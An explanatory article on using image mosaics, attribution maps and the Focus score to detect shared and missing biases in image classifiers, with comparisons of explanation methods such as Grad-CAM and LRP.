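# Finding shared and missing biases in image classifiers with attribution maps and human review

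## What attribution maps and mosaics reveal about a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes, such as "bench" or "plane". Engineers train it on labelled examples, and the rules it learns can give the right answer for a poor reason, such as choosing "bench" because the picture shows a park. Anna Arias-Duart and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed a procedure to find two errors that such rules produce, which they named shared bias and missing bias. They join pictures of different classes into a mosaic, use a second program to map which parts of the mosaic the classifier uses as evidence for one class, and give the revealing cases to people who know the subject.

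### How a classifier scores classes

An image classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The classifier is usually a neural network, made of layers that each perform simple calculations on the output of the layer before. According to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically learns to detect edges, and later layers learn to detect small arrangements of edges, then parts of objects, and finally objects. The last layer gives one score per class. In the review's example, a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" (a toy spaniel) and 0.4 for "white wolf". Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the outputs add up to 1 and can serve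 as probabilities.

A classifier scores every class and answers with the one that scores highest. We can therefore look for what in the picture supports "white wolf" even when the answer was "Samoyed", and mosaics depend on this.

Before training, the network's scores are meaningless. During training, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent runs a few labelled pictures through the network at a time, measures the error between the scores and the labels, and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, to reduce that error. The error depends only on the scores and labels, so a pattern that merely accompanies a class can reduce it just as well as a pattern that defines the class. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class is called a spurious feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the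 XOR Model* (2026) lists backgrounds and secondary objects among the common spurious features in pictures.

Training often fails to correct this, even though the defining pattern also covers the exceptions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains why. Once a spurious feature lets the network fit most examples correctly and confidently, the error on those examples levels off, and training on them does little more to teach the network the defining pattern. The network then overfits the few remaining examples. In the paper's tests on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, a conventionally trained classifier averaged 88.8% accuracy on pictures distributed like its training data, but 32.2% on its worst combination of bird and background.

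A classifier can rely on a pattern that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its own JPEG compression setting and varied how reliably the pictures in a class received that setting. As the link between compression and class grew stronger, networks trained on these pictures became more accurate on test pictures compressed by the same scheme. When the link was strong, they also became less accurate on the original test pictures. ImageNet as published contains a much weaker link of this kind. A person inspecting the pictures would struggle to identify compression traces as the cause, so a procedure that ends in human review will mostly catch cues that people can see.

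### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a relevance, which is a number for how much it counted towards a chosen class (the target class). Positive relevance counts for the target class, and some methods also produce negative relevance, which counts against it. The program that makes the map is called an explanation method. Some explanation methods use quantities inside the network, while others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. The result usually appears as a heat map over the image.

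A map is useful for finding errors only if it has faithfulness, meaning that it reflects what the classifier actually used. Checking this is awkward because nobody holds the correct map. Arias-Duart, Parés and Garcia-Gasulla (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases with Mosaics*, observe that one would have to understand the network's own parameters to know it, and anyone who understood those would not need an explanation method. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

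For a picture of a bench under trees, an attribution map for the class "bench" may place most of the relevance on the trees. A single map can't show whether the explanation method is poor or the classifier has learned to recognise benches by the trees around them. In the second case, the map is, in the words of Arias-Duart and colleagues, "an accurate portrait of the model's behavior".

A classifier can be biased even when its attribution maps highlight the expected object. Arias-Duart, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Biases through Visual Contexts*, trained a small network on computer-generated pictures of four objects in their typical settings. The network classified all 25 test pictures of parks without benches as benches, so vegetation clearly influenced its predictions. Yet in pictures of benches, Grad-CAM, a widely used explanation method, assigned relevance mainly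 to the bench. They concluded that nobody could have identified the park bias from those maps alone.

Researchers have tried to use human annotations as a standard of correctness. A common test, the pointing game, counts how often the pixel with the highest relevance lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classes this as a measure of plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person would point to. Plausibility and faithfulness differ when a classifier is biased. For example, a faithful map of a classifier that recognises benches by trees would fail the pointing game. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) note in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the test assumes the classifier uses only what is inside the box, although networks are known to use context too.

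Other tests alter the picture, for instance by removing the most relevant pixels, and measure the effect on the score. These tests do examine the classifier itself, but a picture with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Arias-Duart and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell whether a strange result comes from a bad explanation method or from the alteration.

### What a mosaic adds

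A mosaic is a grid of unaltered images from different classes, given to the classifier as a single image. The basic design of Arias-Duart and colleagues is a two-by-two grid with two images from the target class and two from other classes, called the outer classes. The classifier did not train on any of the four. Except at the seams, every part of the mosaic resembles the images the classifier trained on, so mosaics avoid the problem with damaged pictures.

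One then computes an attribution map of the whole mosaic for the target class. If the target is "cat" and two of the four images show dogs, the labels determine that the evidence should fall in the two cat quadrants. Relevance anywhere in a cat picture counts as correctly placed, so nobody has to draw a box or assume that the evidence lies on the cat and not on the sofa behind it. The Focus score is the share of a mosaic's positive relevance that falls on its target-class images. *TextFocus*, by Mariotti, Arias-Duart and Cafagna, later applied the idea to text by joining sentences of different classes, and describes the labels as providing an "implicit ground truth".

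The word "implicit" is needed because the labels record what is in each picture but don't guarantee that the classifier keeps the classes separate. Rao and colleagues describe a grid containing two kinds of dog. The classifier recognised each dog correctly when it received the picture alone, but in the grid the features of one dog raised the score of the other's class. An explanation method that put relevance on both dogs may therefore have been entirely faithful. Relevance on a picture from outside the target class has at least two possible causes: the explanation method is inaccurate, or the classifier counts something in that picture towards the target class. Such relevance is still a useful lead when looking for biases, provided that other tests have already shown that the explanation method follows the classifier reasonably well.

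### Shared bias and missing bias

A shared bias occurs when the classifier finds evidence for the target class in an image of an outer class. For example, a classifier of museum artworks used human figures in oil paintings on canvas as evidence for "polychromed wood", the class of painted wooden works.

A missing bias occurs when the classifier finds no evidence for the target class in an image that belongs to that class. For example, a classifier that learned benches from park scenes might find no evidence for "bench" in a picture of a bench in a bare room.

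Both errors can come from one spurious feature. If a classifier relies on vegetation to recognize benches, a mug on a lawn may produce a shared bias, and a bench indoors may produce a missing one. A mosaic therefore exposes a spurious feature only when it includes images where the feature or the label appears without the other. If every available bench picture shows a park and no other picture does, the relevance on the grass always falls in the correct quadrants, so the score is high and the map shows no sign of the problem.

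"Bias" here means any regularity that the classifier has learned. This includes racial and gender biases, but also regularities that are harmless or even wanted. Arias-Duart and colleagues found in 2023 that a road counted slightly towards the answer "fire hydrant", and thought this could be regarded as not dangerous, since hydrants are on the street. They leave the final judgement to an expert in the subject of the pictures. The expert can apply a criterion from Stojnić and colleagues, who remark that harm depends on how stable a correlation is. By that criterion, the road is a tolerable cue as long as the hydrants in the classifier's pictures are always on streets.

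The artworks show why the judgement requires knowledge of the field. According to the art experts who reviewed the mosaics, religious characters are very common in paintings on wood, while works on canvas cover a wider range of themes. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in art history. But human figures are still an unreliable way to tell wood from canvas, because many oil paintings contain people too. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggested adding pictures of polychromed wood without human figures to the training data.

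### Where the method came from

Researchers had already used explanation methods to examine biases. Grad-CAM's developers, for instance, used their maps to confirm visually that a model had a gender bias. But this approach typically requires a person to suspect a bias before looking for it. With mosaics, a person studies the pictures with low scores and forms the suspicion from them. Arias-Duart and colleagues described this as automating the identification of biases, which is somewhat generous, because in the artwork case the scores singled out a pair of classes and art experts had to identify human figures as the common element. Their later description of the technique as "semi-automatic" is more accurate.

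A few months earlier, *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) had already used three-by-three grids of pictures in which each class appears at most once, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the correct picture. It used this measure to rate explanation methods, so relevance on the wrong picture only lowered a method's score. Arias-Duart, Parés and Garcia-Gasulla also rated explanation methods, but then re-examined the low-scoring mosaics as possible evidence about the classifier.

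Their preprint appeared on 28 September 2021. By the last revision, on 28 February 2022, Victor Gimenez-Abalos had joined as an author and the title had become *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*. They presented the work that July in Padua at FUZZ-IEEE, the IEEE's international conference on fuzzy systems. Researchers still use grids. *How to Probe* (2025), for example, uses them to compare classifiers trained in different ways. Newer methods also look for biases that nobody suspected. *MAVias* (2025) begins by using an image-tagging model to list in words what the pictures contain and a language model to separate the features that define a class from those that do not.

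### The steps in order

The full procedure runs from the first mosaic to a retrained classifier.

1. Build mosaics from labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on, and decide how to score them.
2. Choose an explanation method, check that its maps follow the classifier, and compute a Focus score for every mosaic.
3. Select the pairs of classes that deserve attention, and the highest- and lowest-scoring mosaics among them.
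4. Give these mosaics and their maps to a domain expert, who looks for the pattern behind the misplaced or absent relevance and judges whether the classifier ought to use it.
5. Test the suspicion by changing the image. One way is a contextualized mosaic, which places an object image beside an image of a background typical of another class.
6. Adjust the training data so that the pattern no longer predicts the label, for example by adding benches without vegetation.
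7. Retrain the classifier and check whether the bias has gone and whether another has taken its place.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In the artwork study, Arias-Duart, Parés and Garcia-Gasulla stopped at the expert review and only proposed new training pictures. In the 2023 study, Arias-Duart and colleagues added contextualized mosaics, which measure a background's effect from the classifier's scores without an attribution map, but somebody must first name the suspected background. They again recommended changes to the training data without retraining the classifier on them.

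## Building mosaics and computing the Focus score

A two-by-two mosaic consists of two target images and two outer images, drawn at random from a labelled collection and placed at random positions in the grid. Arias-Duart and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size their classifiers had been trained on, so each mosaic measured 448 by 448.

### Choosing the images

None of the four images may come from the training set. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, relaxed this rule for two small collections of mosaics and found no relevant difference when they tried unseen images. But they were comparing explanation methods, and the rule matters more when looking for biases, because a network can memorise the exceptions in its training data. If the training set contained a single bench in a bare room, the network might find evidence for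 "bench" in that picture but none in a new picture of an indoor bench. A mosaic made from the training picture would then hide the missing bias.

Some researchers also filter inputs by how well the classifier handles them. Rao and colleagues used only images that the classifier assigned to a class with a confidence of at least 0.99, because they expected such images to contain little evidence for any other class. Mariotti and colleagues used only sentences that their model classified correctly. These filters make sense for rating explanation methods, since they remove cases where the classifier itself is unreliable. They are a poor choice for finding biases, because the images a classifier gets wrong are among the most likely to show a missing bias. Arias-Duart and colleagues build their mosaics without such a filter.

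The number of mosaics determines which biases can be found. Arias-Duart and colleagues built 100 per target class for three smaller collections and 10 per class for ImageNet. Ten mosaics contain 20 outer images, so each ImageNet target class was paired with at most 20 of the 999 other classes, about 2%. This is enough to estimate an explanation method's average Focus score over the whole collection, but it leaves most pairs of classes untested. To look for biases, the researchers therefore took both outer images from the same class.

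### In-distribution noise

Arias-Duart and colleagues call the outer images noise, meaning an alteration that gives the explanation method a chance to make a mistake. They call this noise in-distribution because it changes only what surrounds each picture, so the mosaic still looks like the classifier's training data except at the seams.

This is also why the mosaic is larger than a normal input. A network that has learned to recognise fur in pictures 224 pixels wide may not recognise it at half that scale.

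The description fits the early layers of a network better than the last ones. Arias-Duart and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. In the early layers, these filters respond to most of a quadrant much as they would to the picture alone. The final layers combine information from the whole input. ResNet-18, for example, averages its last features over all positions, so each picture in a mosaic supplies only a quarter of the average.

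VGG16 and AlexNet, two older networks, originally accepted only inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. The versions in these experiments have an extra pooling layer, which shrinks the features of a larger picture to the size that the final layers require. VGG16's final layers were trained on single pictures, each spread over a seven-by-seven grid of features. A mosaic squeezes four pictures into the same grid, an arrangement that did not occur in training, even if each quadrant looks ordinary.

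The larger input alone does little harm to a convolutional network's accuracy. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on pictures 224 pixels wide classified 77.0% of test pictures correctly at that size and 76.6% at 448 pixels, although larger inputs do shift the statistics of the network's internal responses. Each of those inputs was a single enlarged picture, so the result doesn't show whether the network responds normally to four pictures at once.

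### Classifiers with a fixed input size

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut their input into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Their layers then use attention, a mechanism that lets each token take in information from the others. Attention ignores the order of the tokens, so designers commonly add a positional embedding, a set of learned numbers for each place in the grid of patches. A transformer trained on 224 by 224 pixel images has embeddings only for the grid at that size, so it can't accept a 448 by 448 mosaic without some adjustment.

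The simplest adjustment is to shrink the mosaic. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, built grids of 448 by 448 pixels and scaled them down to 224 by 224. Each picture was then only 112 pixels wide and no longer matched the training size. Such a mismatch can lower accuracy considerably. The ResNet-50 in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* dropped from 77.0% to 65.4% accuracy when the test pictures were 128 pixels wide. Transformers may react differently, but a low Focus score on a shrunken mosaic could come from the shrinking.

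The alternative is to keep the mosaic at full size and stretch the grid of positional embeddings by interpolation, which estimates values for the new positions from their neighbours. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) used interpolation to run transformers trained at 224 pixels on inputs from 144 to 512 pixels wide, a range that includes the width of a standard mosaic.

A full-size mosaic contains four times as many tokens as a training picture, which can still cause problems after the embeddings are stretched. *Spread Too Thin* (2026) examined eleven classifiers with more tokens than they had in training. With twice as many, seven were more accurate than at their training resolution. With sixteen times as many, the eleven lost much of their accuracy. The loss also appeared in models with rotary positions, which have no table of embeddings to stretch because they build position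 into the attention calculation. Multiplying the attention scores by a correction factor recovered a median of 23% of the lost accuracy on enlarged crops and 33% on original pictures. A mosaic's token count falls between the twofold and sixteenfold cases, so it is worth checking that the classifier still scores the classes present in a mosaic above those that are absent.

### The Focus score

To compute the Focus score, one sets all negative relevance to zero and adds up what remains in each quadrant. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums for the two target images, and R₃ and R₄ the sums for the two outer images. The score is

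F = (R₁ + R₂) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄).

Quantus, a Python toolbox for evaluating explanation methods, describes the same quantity as a probability. F is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel lies on a target image, when each pixel's chance of being chosen is proportional to its positive relevance. If a map contains no positive relevance, the denominator is zero, so the mosaic has no score.

Multiplying the whole map by a positive constant does not change F, so one can divide a map by its largest value, as programs often do before displaying it. But shifting the values, for instance so that the lowest becomes zero, would change the score because it would turn evidence against the target class into evidence for it.

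The chance level is 0.5 because the target images fill half of the mosaic, so half of any randomly scattered relevance should fall on them. Arias-Duart and colleagues confirmed this with a VGG16 with random weights, which averaged 0.49 on its mosaics. The grid test of Rao and colleagues uses the same kind of ratio, but its four pictures all come from different classes and only one counts as correct, so chance there is 0.25 and a score of 0.5 is twice the chance level.

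The maximum F is 1. Arias-Duart and colleagues consider a perfect score unrealistic for a whole classifier, and also undesirable because it would suggest that the network had fitted its data too closely and would generalise poorly.

The method depends on the assumption that evidence for a class is more common in images of that class than in other images. Arias-Duart and colleagues expect this assumption to hold better, and F to rise, as a classifier improves. It is weakest for classes that look alike, so Fresz and colleagues used the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog as a deliberately hard case. Someone rating explanation methods will want to avoid such pairs, but they are useful for finding shared biases.

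### How position affects the score

Arias-Duart and colleagues chose random positions after an experiment with a VGG16 that distinguished cats from dogs. They used Grad-CAM to map the evidence for "cat". Two cat pictures can occupy a two-by-two grid in six ways, and the researchers scored 2,812 mosaics for each of these layouts and for random positions.

Layouts with the two cat pictures next to each other tended to score higher than those with the cats on a diagonal. The advantage was larger when the cats filled the top row. Layouts with the cats filling the right side scored slightly higher than those with the cats filling the left.

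Part of the reason may be that Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from a late layer and then enlarges it, so relevance near the edge of one picture can spill onto the next. A mosaic has four borders between neighbouring pictures. All four separate a cat from a dog when the cats are on a diagonal, but only two do when the cats are side by side, so less relevance spills onto the dogs.

Spilling doesn't explain why the top row did better than the bottom, since the seams are the same in both rows. The cause may be the design of VGG16, whose final layers have separate weights for each position and so can treat the top and bottom of a picture differently. Some explanation methods also favor certain positions. Fresz and colleagues noticed that the maps from B-cos networks, which are modified to produce their own attribution maps, highlighted the upper left corner.

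Arias-Duart and colleagues could not assume that the same layouts would do best for other classes or networks, so they randomised the positions from then on. This evens out the effect of layout in an average over many mosaics, but each individual score still depends partly on the layout. That matters in the later steps, when people study individual mosaics with unusually high or low scores. A mosaic with its target images on a diagonal may score low partly because of their position. One remedy is to average the scores for the same four images over all six layouts, which takes six times as much computation.

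### What different errors do to the score

The following invented mosaics show how the two kinds of bias affect F. The numbers for each image are sums of positive relevance.

| Case | Target image 1 | Target image 2 | Outer image 1 | Outer image 2 | Focus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marked bias | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Shared bias | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.62 |
| Missing bias | 40 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
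| Missing bias, with no relevance on the outer images | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the shared-bias mosaic, the first outer image receives as much relevance as a target image. Total relevance rises from 100 to 130 while the relevance on the target images stays at 80, so F falls to 80/130. In the missing-bias mosaic, the outer images are unchanged, but one target image loses nearly all its relevance, so F is 44/64.

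Two mosaics with opposite faults can have the same score, so the score alone doesn't identify the error. For example, if the first outer image in the shared-bias mosaic drew 26 instead of 40, F would be 80/116, which also rounds to 0.69.

The last mosaic is more troubling. The classifier has found no evidence in one of the two target images, yet the score is perfect because none of the relevance is in the wrong place. Fresz and colleagues point out an extreme version of this weakness: an explanation method that put all its relevance on a single pixel would obtain perfect scores and help nobody. (The pixel would have to lie on a target image.)

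A missing bias is hard to detect even when the outer images receive some relevance. Suppose the two target images contribute equally to a score of F, and one of them then loses all its relevance while everything else stays the same. The new score is F / (2 − F). A score of 0.80 falls to 0.67, but a score of 0.95 falls only to 0.90. In the experiments with cats and dogs, Grad-CAM's scores for VGG16 averaged 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.058. By this formula, a typical mosaic in which one target image received no relevance would score about 0.895, which is within one standard deviation of the average and so would not stand out in a list of scores.

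A shared bias has no such limit, and F falls towards zero as the relevance on an outer image grows. Sorting by Focus score therefore tends to put strong shared biases at the bottom of the list and leave many missing biases in the middle or at the top. This tendency is stronger when the classifier separates the classes better.

The remedy is to report R₁, R₂, R₃ and R₄ alongside F. The four sums reveal the empty quadrant in the mosaic that scored 1.00 and distinguish the two mosaics that scored 0.69. They should be calculated from the map before rescaling. A mosaic with sums of 4, 4, 1 and 1 has the same score and proportions as one with 40, 40, 10 and 10, and only the original sums show that its evidence is ten times weaker.

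How comparable such sums are between mosaics depends on the explanation method. Some methods have a property called completeness, which Mariotti and colleagues define for Integrated Gradients and two others. Completeness means that the positive and negative relevance in a map add up to the difference between the class's score for this input and its score for a baseline, such as a black image. The sums therefore have a fixed unit, points of the class's score. Grad-CAM's relevance has no such unit, so its sums are most useful for comparing quadrants of the same mosaic.

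Quantus contains most of the necessary code. One function builds the mosaics from a set of labelled images and the number of mosaics wanted per class. It also returns the index and label of each image used, so users can trace a suspicious quadrant to the original picture. Its other output is a record of which quadrants hold the target class, which the function that computes the Focus score requires. That second function returns one number per mosaic, so users have to sum the relevance in each quadrant themselves. By default, it divides each map by its largest value. It can also replace relevance by its absolute value, but this option is off by default and should stay off for methods that produce negative relevance, because it would count evidence against the target class as evidence for it.

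### Adding negative relevance

Arias-Duart and colleagues suggested in their original paper that the negative relevance, which the Focus score discards, could provide a second measure, and left it for future work. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023) took up the idea in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. A confusion matrix normally counts a classifier's right and wrong answers. Their attribution confusion matrix instead sorts the relevance in a mosaic by its sign and by the kind of image it falls on.

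| | On target images | On outer images |
|---|---|---|
| Positive relevance | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Negative relevance | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Each entry is an amount of relevance. From these four amounts one can calculate the usual measures for classifiers, which Fresz and colleagues list for mosaics:

- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the Focus score.
- Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of the relevance on target images that is positive.
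- Specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of the relevance on outer images that is negative.
- Accuracy, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), is the share of all relevance that has the expected sign. Mariotti and colleagues use it as the score for their text mosaics.
- The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines precision and recall in one number.

Mariotti et al. and Fresz et al. both define FN and TN as sums of negative numbers, so one has to drop the minus signs before computing recall. If TP is 80 and FN is −10, the formula as published gives 80/70, or 1.14, which is impossible for a share. Without the minus sign, it gives 80/90, or 0.89.

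Suppose now that the missing-bias mosaic from the table also has negative relevance. The first target image has 40 units of positive relevance and 5 of negative, and the second has 4 positive and 30 negative. Precision is still 0.69. Recall over both images is 44/79, or 0.56, but calculated separately it is 0.89 for the first image and 0.12 for the second. The classifier treats the second image as evidence against that image's own class, and the Focus score does not measure this.

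But recall falls below 1.00 only when there is evidence against the class on a target image, and a missing bias can also be a lack of evidence. If the second target image received no positive or negative relevance, it would add nothing to TP or FN. A mosaic with 40 positive units on one target image and nothing anywhere else would have both a recall and a Focus score of 1.00. Recall therefore does not replace the sums for each quadrant.

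Attribution maps in general are poor at showing that something is absent. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes experiments in which each classifier had to separate two groups of pictures that differed systematically only in an alteration made to one group. Such a classifier can detect the alteration and default to the other group when it is absent. The reason for classifying a picture as unaltered is then nowhere in the picture, and a map that highlights part of the picture may mislead people about that reason.

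Specificity requires an assumption that the Focus score does not. Mariotti and colleagues, who work with text, assume that evidence against the target class should lie in the sentences of other classes. This is reasonable with two classes, since whatever suggests a dog also counts against a cat. It is less obvious with a thousand classes, because a picture of a teapot may contain nothing that counts for or against "bench", and a faithful map would then leave the teapot blank.

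The extra measures also limit the choice of explanation method. Of the eight that Fresz and colleagues tested, only four gave negative relevance: B-cos, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP. Grad-CAM, which Arias-Duart and colleagues used for their bias examples, was not among them. Even a suitable method may produce too little negative relevance to be useful. The maps from B-cos networks had so little that specificity was close to zero while precision was high. If FN is always tiny in such maps, recall stays near 1 whether or not the classifier has missed a target image.

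An attribution method's settings can also affect how much negative relevance it reports. LRP passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, and one version has separate weights for contributions that raised a unit's output and those that lowered it. Arias-Duart and colleagues set the second weight to zero in the convolutional layers when they computed Focus scores. This doesn't harm the Focus score, which ignores negative relevance, but it discards some of the evidence that recall and specificity are meant to measure. Anyone who wants those two measures should consider how the method and its settings treat negative relevance.

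## Choosing an explanation method and checking that it follows the model

A low Focus score may come from the explanation method rather than the classifier, so anyone searching for biases has to check the method first. Fresz and colleagues advise reading the scores together with the classifier's accuracy.

### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM uses the output of a network's last convolutional layer, which consists of several hundred feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that show how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. In ResNet-18, a standard mosaic produces feature maps of 14 by 14 positions, or 7 by 7 for each picture. Grad-CAM has five steps.

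1. Run the mosaic through the network and store the feature maps.
2. For every number in the feature maps, compute the gradient of the target class's score (before softmax). The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all positions of each feature map. This average is the feature map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results position by position, and replace negative totals with zero.
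5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the mosaic.

Suppose the target class is "cat", a feature map for whiskers has a weight of 0.5, and a feature map for wheels has a weight of −0.2. A position with a value of 4 for whiskers and 1 for wheels receives 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with 0 for whiskers and 5 for wheels receives −1, which step 4 sets to zero, so Grad-CAM maps never contain negative relevance.

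Grad-CAM suits ResNet-18 particularly well because the network averages each feature map over all positions and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant. The gradient is therefore the same at every position, so averaging it in step 3 loses no information. Before step 4 removes the negative totals, the map adds up to the class score minus the constant, so it shows exactly how much each position contributed at the final layer. The map leaves out the earlier layers, however, and the features at one position can depend on pixels some distance away. VGG16 and AlexNet have several more layers after the feature maps, with separate weights for each position, so their gradients vary by position and the average in step 3 is only an approximation.

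Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's weights with a weighted combination of the positive gradients, which should help when a picture contains several objects of the same class.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation computes a map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) covers the whole network. It starts with the target class's score and passes it backwards as relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what they contributed to it. A contribution is the earlier unit's output multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a is the output of unit i, w the weight of its connection to unit j, and R the relevance, the basic rule is

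Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where the inner sum runs over all units k that feed unit j. The procedure repeats this for every layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 4, 2 and −3 from three earlier units, the basic rule divides by their sum, 3, and gives those units 8, 4 and −6. These still add up to 6, but the individual amounts have grown, and over many layers this growth can make a map very noisy. Leaving out negative contributions gives the same three units 4, 2 and 0. Arias-Duart and colleagues did this in convolutional layers. For the fully connected layers, they used the ε-rule, which adds a small number to the basic rule's denominator to prevent division by a number close to zero. For the first layer, they used a separate rule designed for pixel values.

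How well LRP locates relevant regions depends heavily on the choice of rules. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) varied a setting called γ, which gives positive contributions extra weight. With γ at 0.01 or below, the maps often put relevance on the wrong picture in a grid, especially when LRP was run back to the pixels. With larger values, or with positive contributions only, LRP did better than every other method in the study. This is probably because relevance keeps the sign it had near the output when the rules suppress negative contributions. The map at the pixels then largely repeats the division made at the last layer, so the better result only partly reflects a strength of LRP.

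Another weakness of LRP is that it can produce different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every input, if their internal calculations differ. Rao and colleagues showed that, as a result, LRP can even assign high relevance to pixels that have no influence on the score.

### Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME

Integrated gradients builds a series of images that lead from a baseline to the real input. For each pixel, it averages the gradient of the class score across the series and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The 2021 comparison used a black image as the baseline and 30 steps.

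SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the gradients of the class score with respect to each pixel. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the score.

LIME doesn't need access to the network's internals. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, then repeatedly hides a random set of them and records the class score. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, and uses each superpixel's coefficient as its relevance. Arias-Duart and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per mosaic and kept the five most relevant superpixels. This is slow, and it gives the network damaged images, which mosaics were supposed to avoid.

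### The 2021 comparison

Arias-Duart and colleagues computed Focus scores for these five methods and Grad-CAM++ on three network designs and four collections of pictures: cats and dogs, museum artworks, indoor scenes, and ImageNet. They ran LIME on only two of the collections because it requires so much computation. The table gives the mean scores.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | LRP | LIME | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
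|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | AlexNet | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| | VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Artworks | AlexNet | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| | VGG16 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
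| Indoor scenes | AlexNet | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.69 | – | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| | VGG16 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.60 | – | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.73 | – | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| | VGG16 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.79 | – | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.88 | – | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM had the highest mean in eight of the twelve rows. LRP scored about as high on ResNet-18 but lower on the less accurate AlexNet and VGG16 models. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad often scored close to the chance level of 0.5. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, Grad-CAM and LRP both averaged 0.88, compared with 0.61 for integrated gradients and 0.58 for SmoothGrad.

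The spread of the scores also matters, because the search for biases depends on the lowest ones. For AlexNet on indoor scenes, the standard deviation was 0.25 for LRP and 0.14 for Grad-CAM. For AlexNet on artworks, it was 0.28 for LIME. When a method's scores vary this much, many of the lowest will come from the method's own failures rather than the classifier's biases. Arias-Duart and colleagues chose Grad-CAM with ResNet-18 for their search.

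The ImageNet rows also show that the score doesn't depend only on the classifier's quality. ResNet-18 was slightly less accurate than VGG16 in these tests, but its mosaics scored higher with all five methods.

Integrated gradients may have done poorly for at least two reasons other than a lack of information in its maps. One is that it explains the whole network, while Grad-CAM explains only the last part, which is easier. When Rao and colleagues applied both methods at the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients placed relevance about as accurately as Grad-CAM.

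Noise also lowers the Focus score. A noisy map has positive and negative values everywhere, and the score discards the negative ones, which would have cancelled much of the positive noise. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps before discarding the negative values. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the pixels then scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, but only with a blur 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 pixels. A blur that wide also carries some relevance across the seams in the grid.

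### The randomization test

If an explanation method follows the classifier, randomizing the classifier's weights should sharply lower the method's Focus score. Arias-Duart and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM on their mosaics of cats and dogs. The mean Focus score fell from 0.94 with the trained VGG16 to 0.49 with a randomly weighted VGG16.

They then repeated an experiment from earlier research in which maps still looked convincing after some of the network's layers were given random weights. They randomized one more layer at a time in InceptionV3, VGG16 and ResNet-18, starting at the output. Randomizing only the top layer lowered the mean to about 0.5.

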